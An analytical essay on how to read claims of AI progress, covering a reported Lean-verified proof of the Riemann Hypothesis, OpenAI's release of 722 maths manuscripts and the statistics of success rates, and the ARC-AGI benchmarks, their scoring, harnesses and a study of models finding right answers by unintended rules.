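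A day later, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of formal mathematics, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four criteria. The statement has to be correct, and the proof used Mathlib's own statement, which experts had already vetted. The library has to compile, which dozens of people confirmed. The theorem it proves has to match that statement exactly, and two independent tools compared them. The proof has to be valid, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted it.

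The last criterion matters more than it would have a year earlier, because the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture got past Lean's kernel in July. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities also ran them on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

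Two mathematicians checked the proof themselves. Andrew Sutherland at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a log showing that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo got the same result. He also ran a second, independently written kernel on the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on, and it found no errors. An error in the proof now seems very unlikely.

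Understanding the proof is taking longer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, that reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements it doesn't prove. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that people have also shortened the Lean code to 300,000 lines, and to 76,000 with extreme compression. On 22 November, the Clay Mathematics Institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved. Under its rules, the institute considers a prize only after a solution has been published in a suitable outlet, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it.

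The proof is harder to use as evidence about Claude alone. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes about six weeks of collaboration, in which Alpöge directed the search towards certain approaches and Claude proposed and developed arguments. Alpöge wrote that Claude far outpaced him near the end. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that he didn't identify the version of Claude he used. The announcement shows that an expert and a model together can solve a problem of this difficulty. Outsiders can't tell how much of the success depended on Alpöge's choice of direction, or whether Claude would have found the proof without him.

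Some reported details are unreliable. Mint reports that Alpöge's work with AI produced over 250,000 pages, a figure from his note. According to Defector, he later called the figure a joke, and it isn't clear whether he was serious about that.

In early October, Meta made the more modest claim that its Muse Spark model, used through an ordinary chat window, had helped mathematicians write six papers that solve five open problems. The mathematicians are co-authors, so this is mainly evidence that the model is a useful assistant.

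### The 722 manuscripts of 6 October

Tao had told Live Science that AI systems would soon be able to sweep through thousands of conjectures in the literature. He thought the results would look impressive at first and that a few might be high-profile. OpenAI did something similar in October with the model that had produced the Navier–Stokes solution.

OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. It gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), which draws on the public repository. The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI also published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the results. It had disclosed considerably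 less about the results of May and August.

OpenAI hasn't listed the problems that the model failed to solve. Sutherland has called on it to do so, because in his view that is how open science works. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI set up in September had urged AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing used, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that the company released neither the prompts nor the computing time for each problem. But at least some of the prompt wording is public, since a newsletter post by thezvi (2026) quotes a line instructing the model to resolve the problem in full even if it is "open".

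The share of the release checked in Lean depends on what one counts. According to the Hindustan Times (2026), 127 of the solved problems came with Lean code at release, which is 34% of 372. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing the repository, gives the formalised share of the main results as about 42%. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), a column from 18 October, reports about 300 formally verified results out of 372, which would be 81%. But 300 is 42% of 722, so the columnist may have compared a count of manuscripts with a count of families. OpenAI has also promised to add more Lean proofs over time, so part of the difference may come from proofs added after release.

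Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts on 7 October because of a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three belonged to a group with Lean proofs. The company also revised 14 other manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

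Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate. In the newsletter, thezvi argues that the model's own checking must be fairly good, since many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would otherwise have found many more. The argument is reasonable, but he made it soon after the release, when mathematicians had had little time to check the papers, many of which are over 100 pages long. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, and some to contain errors that may be serious. He worries mainly about the ones without Lean proofs. The writing can also make checking harder. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, and Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

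OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, the release is better evidence of what its model can do alone than the Riemann proof is of what Claude can do alone. One exception to the single-prompt account is among the most celebrated results, a partial advance towards the Riemann hypothesis that shows a whole strip of the plane contains no zeros. Sutherland advises treating the single-prompt claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work.

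It's also unclear who chose the problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model had generated these problems itself. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this. If the model did generate some of the problems, they may be skewed towards ones it had a good chance of solving.

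### Why 372 out of 4,000 is a soft rate

Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3%. If every problem were an independent try, the margin of error would be about one percentage point either way, so chance variation matters less than the uncertainty about what the two numbers count.

The 372 are families of results, while the 4,000 are problems. One family could settle several of the posed problems, which would raise the rate. But the families include what The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* describes as "significant progress on" open problems as well as solutions, and counting only solutions would lower it. Many retellings ignore this distinction and say that the model solved 372 problems. Counting only the 127 solved problems that had Lean proofs at release gives 3.2%, which is surely too low, because many of the other proofs are likely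 to be correct.

The 4,000 is a round number. The rate would be 10.6% if the true figure were 3,500, and 8.3% if it were 4,500. OpenAI hasn't made clear whether the model had one attempt at each problem or several. The model had solved more than 100 problems by 21 September, less than a month after its training began, so some of the 372 may have been solved by weaker versions of it than others.

Some of the 4,000 problems may not have been open. Three of the 100 supposedly open statements in *Formal Conjectures* already had solutions in the literature, and the same share of the 4,000 would be 120. Such problems would probably be overrepresented among the successes, since recalling or looking up a proof is easier for a model than inventing one. thezvi also quotes a developer who says that his agents, running on publicly available models, had already solved some of the October problems.

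The three hours of computing are an average over results, so they exclude the failures. If the model spent the same time on every problem, it used 12,000 hours in total, or about 32 for each of the 372 families. The total could be higher if the model ran longer on problems it couldn't solve, or lower if it stopped early on them.

Even so, the October release supports a limited claim about success rate. A single model produced apparently correct results on between a few per cent and roughly a tenth of a list of several thousand mathematical problems. Without a description of that list, nobody can say how the model would do on another one.

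### How many tries it takes to get a story

The other announcements in the table report no such rate, and a success alone reveals little about it. The chance of at least one success in n tries at a success rate of p is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A system that solves one problem in a thousand has about a 98.2% chance of solving at least one of 4,000 problems (1 − 0.999^4000), while a system that solves one in ten has about a 98.5% chance of solving at least one of 40 (1 − 0.9^40).

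The second system is a hundred times better than the first, but both solve four problems on average, so each is almost certain to give its makers something to announce. A reader who learns that a laboratory's model has solved four open problems can't tell the two systems apart without knowing how many problems were tried. OpenAI's ten results in August could have come from a model that solves half of the problems it gets, if the company tried 20, or from one that solves 1%, if it tried 1,000.

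The 4,000 is valuable, even as a rounded figure, because it lets us estimate how many problems a very weak system would solve by chance. A system that solves one problem in a thousand would be expected to solve about four of 4,000, and it would almost never solve 372. So chance successes by such a system can't explain the October results, provided that most of them are correct.

The same reasoning applies across the field. Several laboratories and thousands of individuals now give AI systems open problems, and the public mostly hears about the successes. Even if each tried only a few problems, the total number of attempts would be large.

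The formula assumes that all problems are equally hard, but open problems vary widely in difficulty. Some have resisted experts for a century, while others are open because nobody has worked on them for long. If the system solves problem 1 with probability p₁, problem 2 with probability p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one success becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). One easy problem can make this chance high. Suppose a laboratory tries 40 problems, and its system has a 98% chance of solving one of them and no chance of solving the other 39. The average success rate is only 2.45%, but the chance of at least one success to announce is 98%. If all 40 problems were equally hard, with the same average rate, the chance would be 63%. For a given average, unequal difficulty always makes at least one success more likely than equal difficulty does.

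It also changes what a rate like 9.3% means. The model may have had a 9.3% chance on each of the 4,000 problems, or a 90% chance on 400 of them and a 0.3% chance on the other 3,600. Either way, it would solve about 370. But if OpenAI ran the model again on the unsolved problems, it would solve about 337 more in the first case and only about 47 in the second. More computing would help much less in the second case because the model would already have solved most of the problems it is likely to solve. OpenAI could find out which case is closer to the truth by running the model again on the problems it failed to solve. Publishing the list of those problems would let others do the same with their own models, or at least see whether the unsolved problems are the famous ones.

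The mix of problems also affects the rate. If OpenAI had added 1,000 easy problems that the model solves 90% of the time, the rate would have risen from 9.3% to about 25% without any change in the model. This is one reason not to compare the October figure with GPT-6 Astra's 2 out of 68 on the Erdős problems that Adamczewski and Bloom chose in advance.

Attempts on related problems aren't independent. They share methods, so a good construction can support several manuscripts at once, and a sign error can invalidate several. A hundred successes that all rest on one new technique are weaker evidence of general ability than a hundred unrelated successes.

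### Comparisons with other people's lists

One way to work around the missing list is to count how many problems on somebody else's list AI systems have solved. This only works if its compilers drew it up before the results came out. Otherwise, they may have included a problem, or ranked it higher, because it had just been in the news.

The most widely quoted figure is that the October release included 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. Thezvi attributes it to a source called Proof of Atlas and gives no date for the list. Ninety of 500 is 18%, about twice the overall rate of 9.3%. It would be surprising if the model did better on the most important problems than on the rest, unless importance has little to do with difficulty for an AI. The gap might also arise because OpenAI posed nearly all of the famous problems but only a sample of the obscure ones, because the list counts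 partial progress, or because its compilers knew the results. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing when and how the compilers made the list.

On the day of the release, one commentator asked GPT-6 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 to rank the mathematical discoveries of the previous three years, and reported that 81% of those on the resulting list had come out that day. In Fable's top 100, the share was 59%, so the share seems to depend a good deal on who does the ranking. The lists include only solved problems, so they leave out failures and at best compare AI's successes with human ones.

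Some individual mathematicians' lists of problems clearly predate the release. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, wrote that every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public, whether in a lecture, a paper or a grant proposal, had been solved overnight. This is striking because he did not choose the problems to test an AI. But his account comes from a collection of more than a hundred testimonies on the blog Proofs and Prompts, and mathematicians whose problems remained unsolved had less reason to write one. Public lectures and papers are also obvious places for a company to look for problems, so his may have been among the most likely to end up in the 4,000.

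The website Left to Solve, which opened on 26 November, lists open problems before its volunteers attempt them. An 18-year-old engineering student in France built it in three nights, and volunteers use their own AI subscriptions to work on its tens of thousands of problems. By the following Monday, it reported 2,616 solutions, all with Lean proofs. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* reports that the site separates out already known results and proofs of wrongly stated problems. Many of the solved problems come from an encyclopedia of integer sequences and are little known. The site describes its successes more clearly than most laboratories do, but volunteers choose which problems to work on, so the number listed isn't the number attempted.

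The Millennium Prize Problems are the best-known list that nobody could have tailored to the results, because the Clay Mathematics Institute chose them in 2000. Grigori Perelman proved one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture, soon afterwards, leaving six open at the start of 2026. When OpenAI announced its ten results in August, Brown said that no Millennium problem was among OpenAI's successes. Less than four months later, a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a Lean proof for one case of Navier–Stokes had appeared, besides the unpublished claim about Yang–Mills. Six problems are too few to estimate a success rate, and laboratories have good reason to spend far more on them than on ordinary open problems. Nevertheless, these results are hard to attribute to a favourable choice of problems.

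## ARC-AGI: puzzles made to be new to the solver

The ARC-AGI benchmarks use invented problems, so their designers can make as many as they need instead of relying on a short list of open questions like the Millennium problems. The designers try to write each problem so that no system can have seen it in training but people can solve it without special knowledge. François Chollet published the first of these benchmarks in 2019, while working at Google, and later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs them.

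### Why skill can mislead

AI researchers have mostly compared machines with people by their skill at particular tasks, such as board games. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that these comparisons reveal little about intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill at a task by building in knowledge of it, which he calls priors, or by giving the system more training, which he calls experience. With unlimited priors or experience, a system can reach any level of skill at the task and still be unable to do anything else.

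Chollet's main example is chess. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so a person who plays well must have learned it, and we can infer that this person is good at learning other things too. A chess program doesn't get its skill this way, so we can't infer the same about it. He thinks people who credit the program with intelligence are mistaking the intelligence of the researchers who wrote it for the program's own. In his view, skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to learn a broad range of new tasks.

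Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how efficiently a system gains skill at tasks it doesn't yet know. The measure accounts for the range of tasks, how different they are from what the system is prepared for, and how much prior knowledge and experience the system uses. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and become equally good at an unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds and the other after a million. The first is more intelligent by this definition, although a test of final skill would rate them equal.

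A test built on this idea has to control the solver's prior knowledge and practice. Chollet tried to make his puzzles require only knowledge that humans have from birth or soon after, and he gave the solver only a few examples of each. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation argues that developers' knowledge matters too, because a score stops measuring general ability once someone who knows the tasks has helped prepare the system for them.

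Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when people only want a system to do a particular task. A mathematician who needs a proof need not care how much training went into finding it. But anyone who wants to predict how well the system will do on next year's problems needs to know how much of its success came from preparation.

### How the grid puzzles work

The first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of puzzles on grids of up to 30 by 30 squares in up to ten colours. Nicky Case and Nora Danger describe the format in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. The solver sees two to six pairs of "before" and "after" grids, and must work out the hidden rule that turns each "before" into its "after" and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the rules rely only on concepts that nearly all humans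 share, such as movement, counting and whether two things are the same.

Here is an invented puzzle of this kind, much smaller than most real ones. The letters stand for red, blue, green and yellow squares, and the dots for empty ones.

```
Example 1            Example 2            Example 3
before   after       before   after       before   after
R . .    R R R       . . .    . . .       . . .    . . .
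. . .    . . .       . B .    . B B       . . .    . . .
. . .    . . .       . . .    . . .       G . Y    G G Y
```

After the first example, several rules are possible. The solver might have to fill the top row, fill whichever row contains a coloured square, or extend the coloured square to the right. The second example rules out the first two ideas, because the blue square spreads to its right but not to its left. In the third, green spreads until it reaches yellow, and yellow has no room to spread. So each coloured square extends to the right until it meets either the edge or another coloured square. The new grid is wider than the examples and has coloured squares in two rows:

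```
New grid      Answer
Y . . R       Y Y Y R
. B . .       . B B B
. . . .       . . . .
```

A programmer could write this rule in a few lines of code, but the code wouldn't solve the next puzzle. Memorised answers don't help either, and three examples are too few for statistical learning that needs thousands. Case and Danger compare the puzzles to science in miniature, since the solver observes, forms a theory and applies it. Unlike a scientist, the solver knows that there is a rule and that a person can find it.

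For ARC-AGI-2, the designers removed the puzzles that a brute-force search could solve and usually combined two or more rules in one puzzle. Our example would become harder if the longest line also had to change colour. People need about 30 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

How well people do depends on who takes the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. But 1,729 crowd workers recruited online by independent researchers averaged 64% on the public evaluation tasks, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. The two groups had different puzzles, so difficulty may explain part of the gap, but motivation probably matters too. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation tested more than 400 people and kept only tasks that at least two of them solved within two attempts. The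 average person scored 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

### Public, semi-private and private tasks

The foundation has to publish some tasks so that people know what the test looks like, and hold others back. It divides the tasks into three sets.

- The public set shows people and developers the format. In the first two versions, it also served as training material.
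- The semi-private set is for testing commercial models. These run on their makers' computers, so the foundation has to send them the tasks over the internet, with a small risk that the tasks leak.
- The fully private set is for the foundation's competition, and very few partners ever get access to it.

Keeping tasks private helps only if they also differ from the public ones. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for each private one, and the two kinds were so similar that the foundation suspected practice on lookalike puzzles had raised some scores. ARC-AGI-3 has more private games than public ones, with 55 in the semi-private set and 55 in the fully private set. The private games are harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them.

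The foundation also refuses to list public-set scores on its official leaderboard. To show how little those scores mean, it released a program that gets 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human players' moves.

### Games without instructions

In a grid puzzle, the examples give the solver all the information it needs. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games in which the solver has to gather that information itself. A studio of human designers made all 135 games. The foundation tells a model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to send its moves, but it doesn't explain the rules or what counts as winning.

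The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Each turn, it makes one move, such as pressing one of up to five keys, undoing the last move or clicking on a square, and then sees the result. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. A model can reason for any length of time without using up moves.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and shows the player how the game responds. Later levels add mechanics and combine them with the earlier ones. In the game tu93, for example, the player first has to find the way through a maze, then deal with guards, and later avoid moving patrols. A player who memorises the moves for one level without understanding them will soon get stuck.

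The foundation uses these games to test four abilities: exploring, building a model of how the game works, guessing the goal, and planning a route to it. It bans letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games differ enough, it tests whether one program that solves both could be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. This check compares the games only with each other, so their novelty relative to existing video games depends more on the designers' judgement. A maze with guards, for example, will be somewhat familiar to some people.

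Lucky guessing is another risk, so the foundation ran programs that make random moves for up to a million steps. It rejects a level if random play solves it more than once in 10,000 tries, though it allows a higher rate on opening levels. Random play has a 1 in 355 chance of solving the first level of the game ls20.

### How the foundation tests people

Players came to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. They received a fixed fee of $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished. They had never seen the games before and had one attempt at each, with a limit of 30 minutes. The foundation recorded 2,893 attempts by 486 people at 414 candidate games. It left out the sessions of a few people who clicked quickly through games without trying to solve them.

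The rule that at least two of about ten players had to finish a game is weak. If one person in five can finish a game, there is a 62% chance that at least two out of ten will.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that players made 342 attempts at the 25 public games and finished the game in 145 of them (42%). All ten players who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of 14 finished the hardest. The private games are harder, so their completion rate is probably lower.

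### From moves to a score

The score compares the number of moves a system makes with a human baseline. For each level, the foundation sets the baseline at the median number of moves among the people who completed it. If there are two middle values, it uses the higher one. Because only people who completed the level count, the baseline on the hardest levels comes from just a few players.

If the baseline is h moves and the system needs a moves, its score for the level is:

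level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

A system that needs 20 moves where the baseline is 10 scores (10/20)², or 25%. Squaring penalizes extra moves more heavily than a simple ratio, which would give 50%. The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the 115% cap before squaring, which would allow scores up to 132%, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's current rules both set the maximum score at 115%.

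The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. Here is an invented result for a game with six levels:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline (moves) | System's moves | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% |
| 6 | 6 | 60 | Not completed | 0% |

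The weighted scores add up to 1 + 1.28 + 0.75 + 2.56 = 5.59. Dividing by the total weight of 21 gives 26.6%. The system completed the first four of the six levels at a fairly good pace, but the two it missed account for more than half the weight, so even perfect play on the first four would have scored only 10/21, or 47.6%. The benchmark score is the average over all the games in the set.

To save money, the foundation stops a system that has used five times the baseline on a level. This makes little difference to its score, because completing the level after that point would earn less than 4%.

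The foundation changed the scoring rules in April 2026, three weeks after launch. Previously, the baseline was the second-best player, and no level could count for more than 100%. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could lock a player out of the best route, so comparing everyone with one of the best runs partly rewarded luck. ARC Prize estimated that the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

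In a forum post, *momom2's Shortform*, momom2 calls the contrast between 100% for humans and less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose the measure to get a striking result. The complaint is fair for the 100%, since people finished fewer than half of their attempts at the public games. It matters less for comparisons between AI systems, which are all scored with the same formula. momom2 also objects that the score can't show superhuman play, which is true of the total because it is capped at 100%.

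### The scores from 2020 to 2026

For several years, ARC-AGI-1 was very hard for AI. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the best score was still only about 34% in early 2024, although language models had grown more than 10,000 times larger. In the 2024 competition, one team reached 55.5% but did not publish its method. The best result that the foundation cites for test-time training, which continues to train a model while it works on the test, was 53.5%.

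In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75% at $200 per task and 88% at more than $1,000 per task, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). It was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Less than a year later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 75%, for about 49 cents per task.

Scores started low again on ARC-AGI-2, which launched in March 2025. ARC Prize (2025) reported 0% at launch for language models without a reasoning stage and single-digit scores for public reasoning systems. That spring, o3 at its medium setting scored 3.0%. By December, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 per task, according to ARC Prize, and a system that repeatedly refined the answers of Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54%, close to the human average. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*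 described ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 as effectively saturated by the time ARC-AGI-3 appeared.

Scores in the competition have risen more slowly, because entries must run on limited hardware. The 2025 winner, a team from Nvidia, scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at 20 cents per task. In 2026, Case and Danger combined that team's system with their own program and scored 31.53%. Nobody reached the 85% needed for the grand prize in 2024 or 2025. The foundation has promised to award the prize to the best team in 2026, the last year of the ARC-AGI-2 competition.

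ARC-AGI-3 came out on 25 March 2026, and ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that frontier AI scored 0.26%. Under the revised rules in April, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 0.40%, GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and Grok 4.20 with 0.10%. By August, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30%, according to Four Signals' *Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

In September, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, which gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward its own notes. The score was 99.9% with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's earlier reasoning. Both scores were records. The test covered the 55 semi-private games but not the fully private ones, which are reserved for the competition.

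The 62.7% is for Astra's highest reasoning setting. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at the low setting but 35.2% with reasoning off, so more reasoning didn't always help. The run at the highest setting cost about $26,000, or $475 per game. The foundation paid its human players about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses.

ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even when they solved a game. But with the second harness, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. The foundation now thinks that frontier models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they grasp it, to play about as efficiently as people.

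Google announced its next model, Gemini 4 Argon, at the start of October. ASCII.jp's *Gemini、ついに覚醒か* reports Google's published scores for knowledge work, long documents and software engineering, but none for ARC-AGI. According to ARC Prize (2026), Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition's first interim prize for ARC-AGI-3, for entries up to 30 June. Its small language model plays each game by writing and running Python code.

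The foundation is considering what to test next, including whether AI systems can improve themselves and whether they can innovate without a fixed goal. Case and Danger expect ARC-AGI-4 to be about open-ended innovation, though the foundation had released no official material on it when they wrote. Such a test would be closer to research than the current games, which all have a fixed goal that the designers know, but it would also be harder to score.

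### What a fixed test adds to the discovery record

Most discoveries are announced without the number of problems the AI tried, whereas ARC-AGI-3 fixes the number of games in advance. Every model is tested on all 55 semi-private games, and a level it doesn't complete counts as zero, so Astra's 62.7% includes its failures.

The games also stay the same from one model to the next, and the foundation runs the tests itself. So the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in about five months can't come from an easier selection of problems, as a laboratory's rising number of proofs might. Chollet says benchmarks have the advantage of giving every system the same test, and that others can easily repeat them. He also warns that developers who optimise for a single measure tend to find shortcuts, and a fixed test gives them a clear target.

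Finally, the foundation knows how people did on the same games under recorded conditions, so it can compare Astra's number of moves with theirs. Mathematicians can't make a similar comparison for the unit distance problem, which was open for 80 years, because nobody counted how many people had tried to solve it or how long they had spent.

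## What a high or low puzzle score shows

The ARC Prize Foundation can state exactly how much scores rose between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and on which games, but it's harder to say what the scores measure. A high score might come from the software around the model, a shortcut that happens to give the right answer, or long practice on similar puzzles. Even a real ability to master unfamiliar games might not carry over to other kinds of problems. Low scores can also mislead, because a capable model may fail when the test doesn't let it keep what it has already worked out.

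### What the harness lets a model remember

A game in ARC-AGI-3 can take hundreds of moves, spread over a long series of requests to the model. With the Standard harness, the model's own notes determine how much of its earlier thinking is still available for the next move. According to ARC Prize, the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning in a form that the foundation can't read. It also uses compaction, which replaces the conversation with a summary when it gets too long, so that the system can continue.

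The foundation ran Astra on the semi-private games with both harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort. The costs are to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
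| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the adapter, the reasoning setting hardly affected the score, and every run cost less than the Standard run at the same setting. Where Astra solved a game with both harnesses, the adapter runs took less than a third of the time and used about half as many tokens. The most surprising result is in the bottom row, where Astra's score rose from 35.2% to 96.7% with reasoning off, although it should have had little private reasoning to preserve. Most of that gain probably came from a better record of what had happened earlier in the game.

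OpenAI had complained about the foundation's harness before Astra came out. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous model, had to work out the game again from a list of its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and used compaction instead, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's logs of human play that the average human tester scored 48%. The company sells the interface it recommends, so it stands to gain from this argument, but the foundation's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

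ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. It uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it.

Critics objected mainly to how people used the 99.9% score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a very large rise.

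Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two AI researchers at Stanford, used the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. OpenAI changed several figures around the launch, including Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, which was 98.6% in the draft it sent to journalists. That change may have a harmless explanation. In the foundation's table, Astra scored 98.6% at the maximum setting and 99.9% at the high one, so OpenAI may have switched which setting it reported. Reporting the best of several runs is a mild form of selection bias, but all six scores with the adapter are within about three percentage points of each other.

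Reports also differ on whether rival developers can use the adapter. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes it as inaccessible to them, whereas TNW reports that it uses documented features any developer can call. OpenAI's July post supports TNW's account, because it recommends the same two features to customers. Other companies can build their own harnesses. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with one from Nvidia, and Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar result with the same model. Both are developers' claims about their own products. Outside teams don't normally have access to the private games, so these results presumably come from the public ones.

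The preserved reasoning and summaries contain only what the model saw and worked out for itself. The harness would undermine the score if it supplied the rules of the games, since working those out is the solver's task. The foundation's human players also remembered their earlier thoughts between moves, so in this respect this harness is closer to the human test than the Standard harness is. The 99.9% score is therefore good evidence that Astra can master these games when it has a working memory.

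Letting a model run code is harder to justify when comparing it with people. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model write and run programs. In the maze game tu93, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others to fight guards and predict patrols. The human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

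### Right answers from the wrong rule

Several rules can produce the correct answer to a grid puzzle, and the usual tests check only the answer. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to state their rule as well. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 ARC-style test items designed to be easy for people. Each item focuses on one of 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside.

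The team tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models received the grids as rows of digits, with each digit standing for a colour, as in most ARC tests. In separate runs, they received images. For comparison, the team used unpublished data from an earlier study in which people recruited online solved the same items from images and wrote down their rules.

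The researchers then read the rules and sorted them by hand. Some expressed the intended concept, some fitted the examples in an unintended way, and others didn't fit the examples at all. These are the results for models that received digits and could use Python, next to those for people:

| Solver | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
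| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

One puzzle asked for the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule took the colours that appeared least often and returned the one with the second-lowest code number. This happened to give the right answer, but the code numbers are arbitrary, so the rule could have failed with different colours in the same positions. Another puzzle asked for the shape at the bottom of an overlapping stack. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of its surrounding rectangle. That worked for the examples and would have worked for all the puzzle's test grids, so testing on more grids like these wouldn't necessarily expose the mistake.

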